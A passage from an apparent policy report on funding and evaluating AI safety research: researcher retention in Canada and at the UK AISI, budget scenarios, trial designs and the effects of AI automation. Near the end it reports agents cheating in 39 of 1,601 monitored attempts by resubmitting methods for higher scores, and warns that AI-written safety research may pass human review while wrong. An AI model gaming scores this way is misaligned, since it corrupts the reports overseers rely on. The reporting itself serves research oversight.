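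A ranking cited in ISED's evaluation seems to suggest the opposite. The Paulson Institute, an American think tank, estimated that Canada had 10% of the world's most elite AI researchers (the top 0.5%) in 2019, second only to the United States. By 2022 its share had fallen to 3% and it ranked sixth.

Canada's share of elite researchers can fall even if none of them leave. If it had 10 of 100 elite researchers in one year and 12 of 400 in another, its share would drop from 10% to 3% although it had gained two people. ISED says that Canada's research capacity grew but other countries' grew faster. The programme could have kept 40 people in Canada and still not have offset growth elsewhere. The ranking is also based on papers at a single conference, NeurIPS, so a few authors can noticeably change a small country's share.

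### A funding gap and the chairs who left

In July 2025 CIFAR and the three national institutes warned the government that they would have no way to recruit new chairs after 31 March 2026. The Canadian Press obtained their letter through an access-to-information request and reported on it in *Experts warn Canada risks losing top researchers* (2026). In the letter, CIFAR and the institutes asked for C$186 million over ten years and explained that academics start looking for jobs nine to 12 months ahead. Someone hoping to start in September 2026 would so have begun looking between September and December 2025. The autumn budget did not include the money, and the government published its new AI strategy only in June 2026.

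The organisations that gave this warning also wanted the money. The gap does not seem to have driven out existing chairholders. CIFAR's Elissa Strome told Hemmadi in May 2026 that every current chair had funding until at least March 2027. CIFAR was still recruiting that month, and its new appointments included two researchers from New York University. If the delay did harm, it was probably because candidates took other jobs when nobody could promise them a chair. There seems to be no public count of those candidates.

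The institutes' letter also mentioned chair-holders who had left for ETH Zurich, MIT and Elon Musk's company xAI. Canada loses a professor in each case, but the moves differ for a safety funder because a professor at ETH Zurich can still publish freely and teach students, while a researcher at xAI may not be able to do either.

Other chair-holders founded companies without giving up their posts. In ISED's survey, 19% of respondents said that their research had led to a total of 18 spin-off companies. ISED counts these as an economic benefit, which is reasonable for a general AI programme. But a count of filled posts does not show whether a professor spends most of the week on research and teaching or at a start-up. Jeff Clune, one of Canada's retained chairs, co-founded a company that is trying to build self-improving AI. A safety programme should therefore record how much time holders spend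 on safety as well as where they work.

### Recruitment from abroad in France and the UK

France tried to attract AI researchers from abroad in the first phase of its strategy, partly through the Choose France scheme. The Cour des comptes found that the results fell short of the government's ambitions. Some of those involved blamed unattractive salaries and a lack of help settling in. France nevertheless has more than 4,000 AI researchers, the third-highest number of any country.

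Helping people settle in is much cheaper than matching company salaries. If an adviser costs £60,000 a year and helps 20 recruits find housing, schools and work for their partners, the service costs £3,000 per recruit.

France also struggled to provide stability for the engineers who help researchers use the Jean Zay supercomputer. The government announced an extension of their team in June 2023 but did not commit the first money until December 2024. The auditors say the delay made it harder to manage the staff. Safety laboratories also depend on such engineers, and companies want to hire them, so a retention plan that covers only professors is incomplete.

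The UK government announced the £54 million Global Talent Fund in June 2025. It pays relocation and research costs for up to five years and covers several scientific fields, including AI. Twelve universities and research institutes share the money and aim to bring in 60 to 80 researchers, or £675,000 to £900,000 per researcher. The number of arrivals will be known soon, but whether the researchers stay after the funding ends won't be clear until about 2030.

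### Pay and departures at AISI

AISI pays its technical staff a base salary plus a "technical talent allowance", according to its *Careers*. The allowance presumably lets it pay more than normal civil service rates. AISI also contributes 28.97% of base salary to a pension. If £80,000 of a £145,000 salary were base pay, the pension would add about £23,000, for a total of £168,000. Anthropic's average staff cost is almost six times that, at roughly £960,000 (converted at $1.33 to the pound).

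AISI has still recruited from companies. Geoffrey Irving came from Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung had led the governance team at OpenAI. Keeping senior people has been harder. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024) reported that Nitarshan Rajkumar, a founding member, was leaving less than a year after the institute opened. The table lists later changes.

| Person | Post at AISI | Next step |
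|---|---|---|
| Oliver Ilott | Director | Head of the government's AI Taskforce |
| Geoffrey Irving | Chief scientist | Co-founder of Resolution, a non-profit |
| Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau | Alignment researchers | Co-founders of Resolution |
| Jade Leung | Chief technology officer | Vice-chair of AISI, with a part-time fellowship at Stanford |

None of these five people moved to an AI company. Ilott stayed in government, as Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported. Irving wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that he would continue to advise the institute after moving to California for family reasons. The Cabinet Office said Leung was giving up her full-time roles because of personal circumstances. Higher pay might not have kept Irving or Leung in their posts.

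The changes still weakened AISI's continuity. Ilott's replacement was Adam Beaumont, formerly the chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. By November 2026 de Zoete and Burnikell were running the institute. Resolution announced that more members of the alignment team, which had run the Alignment Project, would join the three founders, so the team lost several people at once. In October 2026 AISI was seeking research directors and a senior person for alignment, according to its *Current openings at AI Security Institute*.

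Well-known departures are a poor guide to turnover across the whole staff. The AI Security Institute doesn't appear to publish how many of its technical employees leave each year or where they go. It has also recruited leaders from Oxford, so some of its hires are losses for universities.

### How many academics leave for industry

In *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (2024), Gofman and Jin tracked AI professors who left North American universities for companies. Departures rose from none in 2004 to about 40 in 2018. Students at the affected universities later founded fewer AI start-ups and raised less money. The effect was clear when the universities lost tenured professors or deep-learning specialists. Gofman and Jin think the most likely reason is that the students learned less about AI. Students who learn less about AI would also be less able to do safety research.

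*The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2021) found that deep-learning researchers and those whose papers had more impact were especially likely to move to industry. After the move, their influence, measured by citations, grew at first but declined the longer they stayed. More recently, Akcigit and colleagues found that publications fell sharply after permanent moves (see the opening section).

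Star-researcher programmes choose the people whom companies are most likely to want. Suppose a government funds five stars, each with a 10% chance of leaving in any year. The chance that all five are still there after five years is only 7% (0.9^25), and each departure disrupts a fifth of the programme. With 100 smaller awards and the same departure rate, the government would expect to lose the same share of its researchers over five years (41%), but it could replace them gradually, and no single departure would matter much.

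New graduates are leaving universities too. According to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2024*, about 71% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada took jobs in industry in 2022, and 20% in academia. In 2011 the shares were almost equal, at about 41% each. The 2022 figures predate most of the recent rise in company pay, so the split may now favour industry even more.

### What a field loses with a star

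Economists have studied stars who died unexpectedly to find out how much a star contributes to other people's work. These deaths are useful because they are rarely related to how well the field is doing. In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang examined 112 eminent life scientists who died while still active. The scientists' co-authors produced 5% to 8% less work, adjusted for quality, and their output did not recover. The loss was greatest for co-authors who worked on similar ideas, and being in the same building mattered less.

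*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined the fields of 452 star researchers after their deaths. Collaborators published less in the field, but people who had never worked with the star published about 8% more. Within five years, the newcomers' papers made up for the collaborators' lost output. These papers drew on different earlier work and were unusually likely to become highly cited. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a field's leader. Newcomers were less likely to enter a field where the star's collaborators still controlled funding and journals.

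When a researcher leaves, fewer newcomers might enter AI safety than would enter a field in the life sciences. The life sciences have many trained researchers and large public grants, so someone is usually ready to take up a neglected subject. AI safety has far fewer experienced people, and companies also compete for the newcomers.

Unlike a star who dies, one who changes jobs remains active. He or she can hire former students and colleagues, so the old institution may lose a whole team. The move from AISI to Resolution is an example. But the star can also keep publishing, give advice and eventually return. If the star continues to dominate the field from a company, outsiders may remain as reluctant to enter it as before.

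The finding about collaborators is safer to apply, because students lose guidance when their supervisor leaves, whatever the reason. A funder should continue to pay those students and help them find new supervisors. The finding about newcomers is a reason to limit how much a funder spends to retain a star. If a professor with a £3 million chair leaves halfway through, the funder could spend £500,000 of the remaining £1.5 million on protecting the existing team and offer the rest in an open call on the same subject. The reviewers should include people who have not worked with the professor.

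### Salary and computing

No government can match company pay for many people. Raising one researcher's pay from £145,000 to £960,000 would cost as much as hiring more than five others at the top of AISI's pay range. But a funder doesn't need to match company pay in full, because many researchers will accept less for freedom or a public purpose. It needs to persuade those close to leaving to stay.

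A general pay rise is an inefficient way to keep researchers who might leave, because most of the money goes to people who would have stayed anyway. If a laboratory gives 100 people an extra £20,000 each, it spends £2 million a year. If departures fall from 15 to 10 a year as a result, the laboratory has spent £400,000 for each one prevented. Individual counter-offers are cheaper, but they reward people for threatening to leave and may annoy those who don't. A compromise is to set aside a modest fund for researchers whose skills are hard to replace, and to review their pay before they look for another job.

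Access to computing can keep researchers in public and academic posts if their experiments would otherwise be impossible. ISED's interviewees said access to computing at the institutes helped attract talent, but nobody appears to have measured how many people it kept. It may be more valuable than a pay rise to someone who studies large models, though it would do little for a theorist. A shared machine can also help many researchers at once.

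Access to unreleased models is another attraction of working at AISI, but the government does not fully control it. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported in September that AISI might not get to test new models from either company. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. If this continued, staff who had joined to study the newest systems would have less reason to stay. A funder should support some work that uses public models, so that researchers don't leave because a company withholds its new ones.

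### Longer awards and joint posts

Longer awards help most when the competing offer is another insecure job. Professors in Myers and Tham's survey valued an extra year on an award at about $50,000, which could easily decide a choice between two universities but is tiny compared with the gap between academic and company pay. Permanent posts are more attractive than long grants, so France's temporary contracts are a weakness.

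The timing of a renewal decision matters as much as the length of an award. Academics start looking for jobs early, so a funder that decides three months before an award ends will lose people whose awards it intended to renew. It should decide at least a year before the end and guarantee enough money for students to finish even if it doesn't renew.

Joint posts let a researcher earn a company salary for part of the week and keep teaching. Three professors at the University of Alberta, including the Turing Award winner Richard Sutton, led DeepMind's office in Edmonton. DeepMind has since closed the office, but all three are still at the university, and CIFAR renewed their chairs in May 2026. Three cases are too few to show that joint posts prevent departures, but they show that an academic post can continue after a company closes its local office.

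When a researcher takes a half-time post, the university keeps half of their work if they would otherwise have left completely, but loses half if they would have stayed full-time. The university gains overall if more than half of those who take such posts would otherwise have left. It should therefore limit the posts to researchers with serious outside offers.

Joint posts also create conflicts of interest. ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, took a senior role at Anthropic in 2026 and intended to remain at the agency. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the parliamentary science committee, called this a "clear conflict of interest" in a letter to the AI minister (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She asked whether some conflicts are too serious to manage by having the person step aside from particular decisions. A professor has less influence over public money than an agency's chair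 but faces a similar problem when evaluating an employer's model. A joint contract should bar the holder from judging the company's models or grant applications, and it should protect the right to publish the university half of the work.

### Training more people

A funder can also train more researchers and accept that some will leave. If a doctorate costs £110,000, the £400,000 that the laboratory in the earlier example spent to prevent one departure would train between three and four students. At the 2022 rate, fewer than one of them would take an academic job. The others might still work on safety in companies or government, so training looks like a better way to enlarge the field than to staff universities.

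Training is also slow. Resolution says that a shortage of experienced researchers limits how quickly funders can spend their money, and admits that its own hiring may make the shortage worse. It doesn't plan to hire people who still need substantial mentoring, but wants others to create postdoc-like jobs for young researchers with their own ideas. Public programmes are well placed to do this because universities already supervise students. They would still need to retain enough senior researchers as supervisors, so they cannot shift all their retention spending to training.

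A safety programme with little money should probably start with early renewal decisions and help with relocation, since both are cheap. Computing should come next if researchers need it. Large pay rises make sense only for a few people whose departure would stop important work.

### Moves to company safety teams

Many researchers who leave for companies keep working on safety, and some can do more there. Irving says research is easiest inside a company if it needs full-scale training runs or complete access to the internals of the newest models. When he left DeepMind, he thought most of the safety work he cared about was of this kind. He now thinks he was wrong and that there is much more room for independent research.

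Whether a move is a loss depends on what the government was paying for.

| Destination | Can still work on safety | Usually publishes openly | Independent of AI developers | Usually trains students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign university | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Government laboratory | Yes | Partly | Mostly | Rarely |
| Independent non-profit | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Sometimes |
| Company safety team | Yes | Partly | No | Rarely |
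| Company product team | Seldom | Partly | No | Rarely |

A programme set up to provide independent tests loses nearly all the value of a researcher who joins the company being tested, while a programme that aims only to get developers to use safer methods may benefit from the move. Resolution's founders stayed outside companies partly because they could speak out more easily from there if they found that alignment is very hard. They also feared being drawn into the same few approaches that companies already use.

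If a company hires a professor when it would otherwise have hired someone almost as good, its safety work improves only by the difference between the two people. The university loses all of the professor's work until it finds a replacement, which may be difficult in a small field. The move therefore does more harm to safety as a whole when the professor has rare teaching or testing skills, and less when the company has a problem that few other people could solve.

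Some moves to industry are temporary. David Duvenaud, one of the few Canadian chair-holders who specialise in AI safety, spent an extended sabbatical on Anthropic's alignment team and then returned to the University of Toronto. A returning professor can teach students methods that companies rarely publish, although confidentiality agreements may limit this.

A funder could let a chair-holder take up to two years of unpaid leave to do safety work at a company. It would keep paying the chair-holder's students, who would need a second supervisor from the start. The chair-holder could return without reapplying, after declaring any shares in the company and agreeing not to evaluate its models for a fixed period. If the chair-holder didn't return, the funder would give the remaining money to someone else.

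## Dividing a budget and testing whether it worked

Suppose a government has £100 million to spend on AI safety research over five years and is comparing three plans. Plan A pays for one institute with 60 staff and £40 million of computing. Plan B keeps 10% for administration and makes 200 grants of £450,000 through open calls. That is the average Alignment Project award, if the AI Security Institute's £27 million went equally to its 60 projects. Plan C is a mixture:

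| Part of Plan C | Cost |
|---|---|
| A centre with 20 staff and £15m of computing | £35m |
| 12 safety chairs at £1m each | £12m |
| Yearly open calls, 60 grants in all | £27m |
| Administration | £6m |
| Reserve with no fixed purpose | £20m |

The other figures in the example are also assumptions. A year of one person's work costs £200,000 at the institute or the centre, which need engineers and secure buildings, and £150,000 at a university. Grant-holders and chair-holders spend a sixth of their money on computing. Plan B makes 40 grants a year and Plan C makes 12. No single experiment uses more than a quarter of an institute's computing budget.

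| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of research work | 300 | 500 | 317, plus 111 if the reserve goes on grants |
| Separately chosen recipients | 1 | 200 | 73, plus 44 from the reserve |
| Computing for the largest experiment | £10m | £75,000 | £3.75m, or more with the reserve |
| Money already spent if the largest recipient fails halfway | £50m | £225,000 | £17.5m |
| Money the funder can still redirect at the start of year three | None | £54m | £36m |

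Plan B employs the most people but cannot pay for a large experiment. Its 200 projects will also use far fewer than 200 different approaches, because applicants read the same papers and respond to the same call for proposals.

The last row depends on who redirects the work. Plan A's director could move 60 people to a new question within weeks, faster than any open call could. But if the director is wrong, the funder can do little unless the contract includes staged payments and stopping rules. Under Plan B, the funder can choose a new subject each year for the next £18 million, but it has little control over teams that are already working.

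### When the preference reverses

A year of work at the institute may be worth more than a year on a grant, because the staff have more computing, better engineering and perhaps access to unreleased models. The next table shows each plan's output for different values of an institute year, counting a year on a grant or chair as 1. It assumes Plan C spends its reserve on grants.

| Value of an institute year | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
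|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 500 | 428 |
| 1.5 | 450 | 500 | 478 |
| 2 | 600 | 500 | 528 |
| 3 | 900 | 500 | 628 |

Plan A is better than Plan B if an institute year is worth more than 1.67 grant years (500 ÷ 300). That is hard to believe for theoretical work, since a mathematician needs little equipment. An institute year is probably worth more than that for experiments that train large models, because a £75,000 computing budget may not produce a usable answer.

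The second assumption to change is that the institute survives. Suppose an institute year is worth 2, but the institute might collapse or change purpose halfway through and produce nothing useful afterwards. If the chance of that is one in three, Plan A's expected output falls from 600 to 500, the same as Plan B's. The Alan Turing Institute and ARIA's cancelled laboratory suggest that this risk isn't negligible, though two cases are too few to estimate its probability.

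Plan C comes second in every row because the calculation assumes output is proportional to money, which favours putting everything into the better option. The result changes if only a few large experiments are worth doing. Suppose the first 100 years of institute work are worth 2 each, and after that the institute's staff do the same kind of work as everyone else. Plan A then produces 400, Plan B 500 and Plan C 528. In this version, Plan C always beats Plan A, and it beats Plan B if the early institute years are worth more than about 1.7 each.

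Before choosing, a funder could ask twenty researchers to name safety experiments that need more than £1 million of computing and explain what question each would settle. If the credible experiments would cost £15 million in total, a centre the size of Plan C's is about right. If they would cost £40 million, Plan A looks better. If nobody can name more than one or two, the funder could pay for those separately and spend the rest on grants.

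### What chairs and grants cost per year

The names of funding schemes are a poor guide to how much they pay. The table converts Canadian awards at C$1.85 to the pound.

| Award | Total | Length | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR Catalyst grant (2025) | £54,000 | 1 year | £54,000 |
| Canada CIFAR AI Chair (May 2026 average) | £309,000 | 5 years | £62,000 |
| Alignment Project grant (average) | £450,000 | Up to 2 years | £225,000 or more |
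| Turing AI Acceleration Fellowship (average) | £1.3m | 5 years | £260,000 |
| Canada Excellence Research Chair | £5.4m | 7 years | £770,000 |
| Turing AI World-Leading Researcher Fellowship (third round) | £5m | 5 years | £1m |

An average Alignment Project grant pays at least three and a half times as much per year as a Canadian AI chair, although the grant programme is considered "broad" and the chair programme "elite". By Davidson's figures, the average chair pays about C$114,000 a year, close to the C$100,000 of a one-year Catalyst grant. The chair and the Catalyst grant differ mainly in how long they last and how freely the holder can spend the money.

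Grant length matters because a professor can't promise a student three or four years of support from a one-year grant. Suppose a researcher relied on five Catalyst grants in a row instead of a chair. After winning the first, a researcher with an 80% chance of winning each of the four renewals would have a 41% chance (0.8^4) of being funded for all five years, and would have to write five applications to get there.

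A Catalyst grant funds C$100,000 of safety research a year if the team keeps to its project. Chair holders are free to choose their research, so a chair funds as much safety research only if its holder spends at least 88% of the money on it (100 ÷ 114). Few holders of a general AI chair would do that. The restricted safety chair described earlier would avoid this problem.

Neither award pays for a research group. The two pay almost the same amount per year, so a funder would learn little about large versus small awards by comparing them.

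### Why cost per paper misleads

Comparing programmes by cost per paper would badly mislead a safety funder, even though it is the easiest method. Suppose a theorist with £150,000 writes five papers, while a team with £5 million trains several large models and writes two. The theorist's papers cost £30,000 each and the team's cost £2.5 million each. The team's work could still be the better purchase if its experiment persuades a developer to abandon a training method that makes models deceptive.

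AI has made the number of papers an even worse measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of five AI agents propose and test ways to correct faults such as deception and flattery in small language models. The agents wrote a short paper on each method before testing it. A team worked for up to 48 hours and produced roughly 150 scored methods, at about $4 an hour per agent. Each paper therefore cost about $6 in model use, plus the cost of processors for training, so a programme that paid for papers would soon receive more than anyone could read.

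### Measuring safety output

Expert panels can judge whether research was useful for safety. Three years after the awards, a funder could show a panel the best work of each funded and unfunded applicant, without names or funding details, and ask how much harder it would be to prevent serious harm without that work. The unfunded applicants would serve as a comparison group.

The panel needs several members, since reviewers often disagree. If r is the correlation between two reviewers' scores, the reliability of an average of n reviewers is

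R = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If r is 0.3, a single reviewer has a reliability of 0.3, five reviewers have 0.68 and ten have 0.81. The formula assumes that reviewers make independent mistakes. Reviewers from one school of thought would share blind spots, and adding more of them to the panel would not remove those.

Funders should also find out who uses the results. Once a year, a funder could ask AI developers which publicly funded methods they used to train or test their models, and what they would have used otherwise. It could ask regulators the same questions about the methods behind their rules and standards. Companies have a reason to exaggerate, so the funder should ask for an example that an outsider can check. Companies may also adopt a method because it is cheap and doesn't interfere with the product, so adoption alone doesn't show that the method makes models safer.

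Replication tests whether a result is true. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that independent replications are uncommon in mainstream AI and that researchers have little incentive to break published results. It says funders and institutions should reward audits at least as highly as original discoveries, because a false safety claim could be catastrophic. In the £100 million programme, £3 million would pay for 50 replications at £60,000 each. If the funder chose them at random from the finished projects and 30% failed, it could estimate the whole programme's failure rate to within about 13 percentage points. The funder should choose additional replications by importance, starting with any result that a developer relies on when releasing a model.

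A programme meant to enlarge the field should count the newcomers who stay. A workable definition of such a newcomer is someone who had published nothing on AI safety before the award and still spends at least half of their working time on it two years after the award ends. The funder has to record each applicant's earlier work at the start, because that history is slow to reconstruct later and easier to interpret generously.

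Combining these measures into a single score would hide the most useful information. A test for dangerous behaviour has mostly failed if nobody uses it, but a theory project may be excellent even if it has no users for ten years.

### Designs that can show what the money did

A funder can use these measures to tell what an award caused only if it knows what similar people did without one. It can find that out in three practical ways.

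The cheapest test is to compare applicants just above the funding line with those just below it, as in the Dutch and American studies described earlier. The Alignment Project could do this now by following up the shortlisted teams it turned down. Comparing all 60 winners with all 41 rejected teams would exaggerate the effect of funding, because reviewers chose the winners for their quality. Comparing the 20 teams closest to the line on each side would be fairer, but AISI would need to have kept the scores.

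A partial lottery gives a clearer answer because the funder doesn't have to assume that scores near the funding cutoff are uninformative. The funder does need to keep in touch with applicants who lose the draw. Offering each of them £500 to answer a yearly survey would cost little and keep most of them responding.

Staggered starts let a funder support every team that deserves it. For example, it could choose 60 teams and randomly assign 30 to start in January and 30 to start a year later. During the first year, the second group shows what would have happened without the money. This suits quick outcomes, such as whether a team hires people or enters the field, but it can't measure anything that takes longer than a year. It also delays half the research, which is hard to justify unless the money arrives in instalments anyway, as the Alignment Project's did because some partners joined later.

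All three designs can also compare types of award. A funder unsure whether to make grants longer could select 60 teams, then give a randomly chosen half £450,000 for one year and the other half the same sum for three years.

No such method can evaluate Plan A, because a single institute has no comparison group. The funder would have to rely on expert panels, records of use and its own judgement. This is a drawback of concentrating the money, because the government would learn less about how to spend its next £100 million.

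### What 60 awards could detect

Small programmes can detect only large effects. Researchers usually express an effect in standard deviations, a measure of how much results vary between people. For two groups of n₁ and n₂ people, the smallest difference that a study has an 80% chance of detecting, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, is about

d = 2.8 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

The last column expresses this as the share of the weaker group that an average member of the stronger group would have to outperform. With no effect, that share would be 50%.

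| Comparison | Groups | Smallest effect (d) | Share outperformed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All winners against all shortlisted losers | 60 and 41 | 0.57 | 71% |
| Applicants nearest the funding line | 20 and 20 | 0.89 | 81% |
| A draw of 30 winners from 50 bids | 30 and 20 | 0.81 | 79% |
| Two kinds of award, 60 in all | 30 and 30 | 0.72 | 77% |
| Two kinds of award in Plan B | 100 and 100 | 0.40 | 65% |

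The first comparison is the most sensitive but also the most biased. A study of 60 awards can reliably detect only effects of about 0.7 or more. If half of the losers in the 50-bid draw were still working on safety two years later, about 86% of the winners would also have to be for the study to have a good chance of detecting a difference.

Many effects are much smaller. Jacob and Lefgren estimated that an NIH grant raised publications by 7%. If the standard deviation of publications equals the average, that is an effect of 0.07 standard deviations, and a study would need about 3,200 people in each group to detect it. A safety grant may make a much bigger difference to someone who would otherwise leave the field, so retention of newcomers is a better outcome for a small trial than the number of papers.

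Two common problems make the effect even harder to detect. If a third of the applicants who don't win a grant find similar money elsewhere, the measured effect shrinks by a third and the study needs 2.25 times as many people. Unreliable measurement also shrinks the measured effect. With the five-person panel described above, a true difference of 0.87 would appear as 0.72.

Stafford, Rombach and colleagues (2023), in *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?*, worked out what a trial at a large British health funder would require. A 90% chance of detecting an effect of 0.4 would take 264 funded studies, or 1,320 applications at a 20% success rate. They estimated that the funder would need 7.3 years to collect that many applications, but this figure seems to leave out one of its four panels. Including all four would shorten the period to 5.5 years. Final results on benefits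 to patients would arrive in about year 17. The trial itself might cost £1 million, excluding the grants, which the funder would award anyway.

A safety funder can't wait 17 years, but it can get results sooner by choosing outcomes that appear early and pooling its data with others. The Alignment Project's partners include CIFAR and Australia's AI Safety Institute. If the three ran the same draw and follow-up survey, they could reach 200 people several years sooner than any one of them alone. They would have to agree on the measures before the first award, or each would collect slightly different data.

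Stafford and colleagues also describe a "shadow" experiment, in which the funder makes its decisions as usual and works out what another method would have chosen. For instance, a second panel could score the Alignment Project's 101 proposals without seeing the first panel's decisions. If the panels agreed on only 40 of the 60 winners, AISI would know how much luck was involved. A shadow experiment doesn't change the real awards, but it can't show how the rejected projects would have turned out.

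Funders can answer some questions without awarding grants. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, randomly assigned people to one of two AI models. Everyone had eight hours of active work to make the same training program run faster. People using the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. A safety funder could use the same design to compare computing budgets or forms of expert support over a week. The results would apply only to well-defined tasks, because participants wouldn't choose what to work on.

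### Trials by research funders

The British Academy's partial lottery covers £10,000 grants for projects in the humanities and social sciences. In autumn 2024 the Academy extended the trial to seed funding for early-career researchers.

*Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change …* (Thomas, Barnett and Emond) found that many more people applied once the lottery began, and that the rise was larger among Asian and British Asian applicants. Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) reported that minority scholars were also winning more grants and that rejected applicants were more willing to accept the outcome. These findings come from comparing the years before and after the switch, so other changes in the same period could explain part of the rise. Emond also works for the academy.

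The British Academy has promised a full analysis of the lottery's effects on grant outcomes once the trial ends. So far, the trial shows that a lottery can attract more applicants, which would have both benefits and drawbacks for a safety call where more than nine in ten applicants are already rejected.

Other funders have tested different parts of the process. *Sceptics and champions* (Davies and Ingram, 2025) reports participants' views of a partial lottery for research-culture funding. A programme of talks from AFIRE, a forum for funders, lists a Dutch field experiment on whether a proposal's text affects the decision, a Danish scheme that hides names from both sides, and a German trial of distributed review, in which applicants assess one another's proposals. Distributed review would bring in far more reviewers for a call for AI safety proposals, but in a small field applicants would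 often judge direct rivals.

These trials mostly study how funders choose what to fund. To test whether a few large awards work better than many small ones, a randomised trial would have to vary award size. Britain has the staff and money to run one. UKRI's *UK Metascience Unit* has £49 million for 2026 to 2030 to study how research funding works, including through large randomised trials inside UKRI. A safety programme could ask the unit to design its evaluation before the first call opens.

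### What changes as AI does more of the research

The calculations so far treat people as the main source of research, but AI models are taking on longer tasks. METR measures a task's length by the time people need to finish it. In its original figures, the length of task that the best models could complete doubled every four months. If that rate continued, the length would grow 64-fold during a two-year grant. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that some abilities were still improving exponentially in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that these abilities are also getting harder to measure.

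Chen and colleagues tested agents on safety research. They asked 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety to spend up to eight hours each on a method for correcting one of the faults. After an average of 6.4 hours, the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults for which people had proposed one. The comparison favoured the agents, because they could learn from repeated attempts and the people could not. But the agents cost $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 an hour for the researchers. Running an agent all year would cost about £26,000, excluding experiments, which is less than a fifth of the cost of a university researcher in the example.

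Cheap labour makes computing more important, because someone has to test all the new ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple equation for progress in AI software:

progress = labour^0.55 × computing^0.45

If AI multiplied everyone's labour by ten while computing stayed the same, progress would rise only about 3.5 times (10^0.55).

In the £100 million example, the equation puts Plan A 17% ahead. Plan B has more labour (500 years of work against 300), but only £15 million of computing against £40 million. The gain from AI doesn't affect this result, because it multiplies both plans' labour equally. If Plan B's teams spent 45% of their money on computing instead of a sixth, Plan B would have 330 years of work and £40.5 million of computing, and would come out 6% ahead.

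The exponents describe AI development in general, and a theorist's work depends much less on computing. The calculation also treats 200 small computing budgets as one. A government would have to spend the £40.5 million on a shared machine for any team to run a large experiment.

Tadepalli challenges an estimate in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and tentatively credited AI with 80% of the acceleration (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more computing for them, and that AI itself then explains less than half of the acceleration. A funder that gave its grantees AI agents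 but no extra processors should expect a much smaller gain than Anthropic's.

Regulation could provide far more computing than grants can. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a rule that moves an AI company's computing from customers to safety research. In one version, moving it early cuts the probability of catastrophe from 25% to 14%. Those figures depend on the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. If governments adopted such a rule, Plan A's £40 million of computing would add little, and public money might do more good paying people to check the companies' results.

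Researchers' productivity also depends increasingly on their access to models. In METR's pilot, a better model helped almost as much as doubling the time available. Giving every grant-holder a budget for the best public models is cheap and doesn't require concentrating funding. But companies will share unreleased models with few outsiders, so the further ahead of public models those are, the stronger the case for a centre like Plan C's.

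Research that is easy to check will probably be the first to become cheaper to fund. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, expects AI to automate experiments before it automates the conceptual work of deciding what to measure, which makes good measures more valuable. METR's latest tests give some support for this. Models were asked to design new evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, also found that none of six models met the standard the research group Epoch AI expects of its employees.

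This favours grants instead. People who work out what to measure need little computing, and reviewers can't easily tell which of them is right. A government could keep a centre for large experiments and still spend more of its budget for people on small awards to theorists, evaluators and experts from other fields. It should retest the assumption every year, since an AI model that designed a useful evaluation would weaken the case for grants.

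Checking the results may become the hardest part. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that AI-written safety research could look convincing and still be wrong, even if no AI system is trying to deceive anyone. Training rewards work that human reviewers approve of, so the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones that reviewers miss. Bowkis and colleagues expect human researchers eventually to judge this work much as a funding body judges the output of a grant. The evidence on peer review gives little reason to think people will do this well.

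Chen and colleagues' agents were easier to supervise because the researchers had fixed the tests in advance, but monitoring still found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these involved agents resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance. None became a reported result. An agent working on a vague question would have no fixed score to cheat on, but a person would find it harder to notice its wrong answers.

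Outside checkers need access to evidence as well as time. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep confidential information from other developers. Other researchers therefore can't fully check METR's conclusions. An institute with secure facilities and a legal right to see such evidence could check them better than 200 small teams could, provided that more than one group inside it reached a conclusion independently.

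Automation also weakens the main advantage of Plan B. If 200 teams use the same AI model to generate ideas, many will receive the same ones. When Chen and colleagues' agents proposed methods for the flattery problem, 98% of the methods used one technique. Bowkis and colleagues warn that agents with shared training may also make the same mistakes, so ten studies that agree could provide much less evidence than they seem to. A funder could ask applicants which parts of a proposal came from an AI system, and count approaches instead of projects. It could also require a different model and people from a different team to check any result that a developer wants to rely on.
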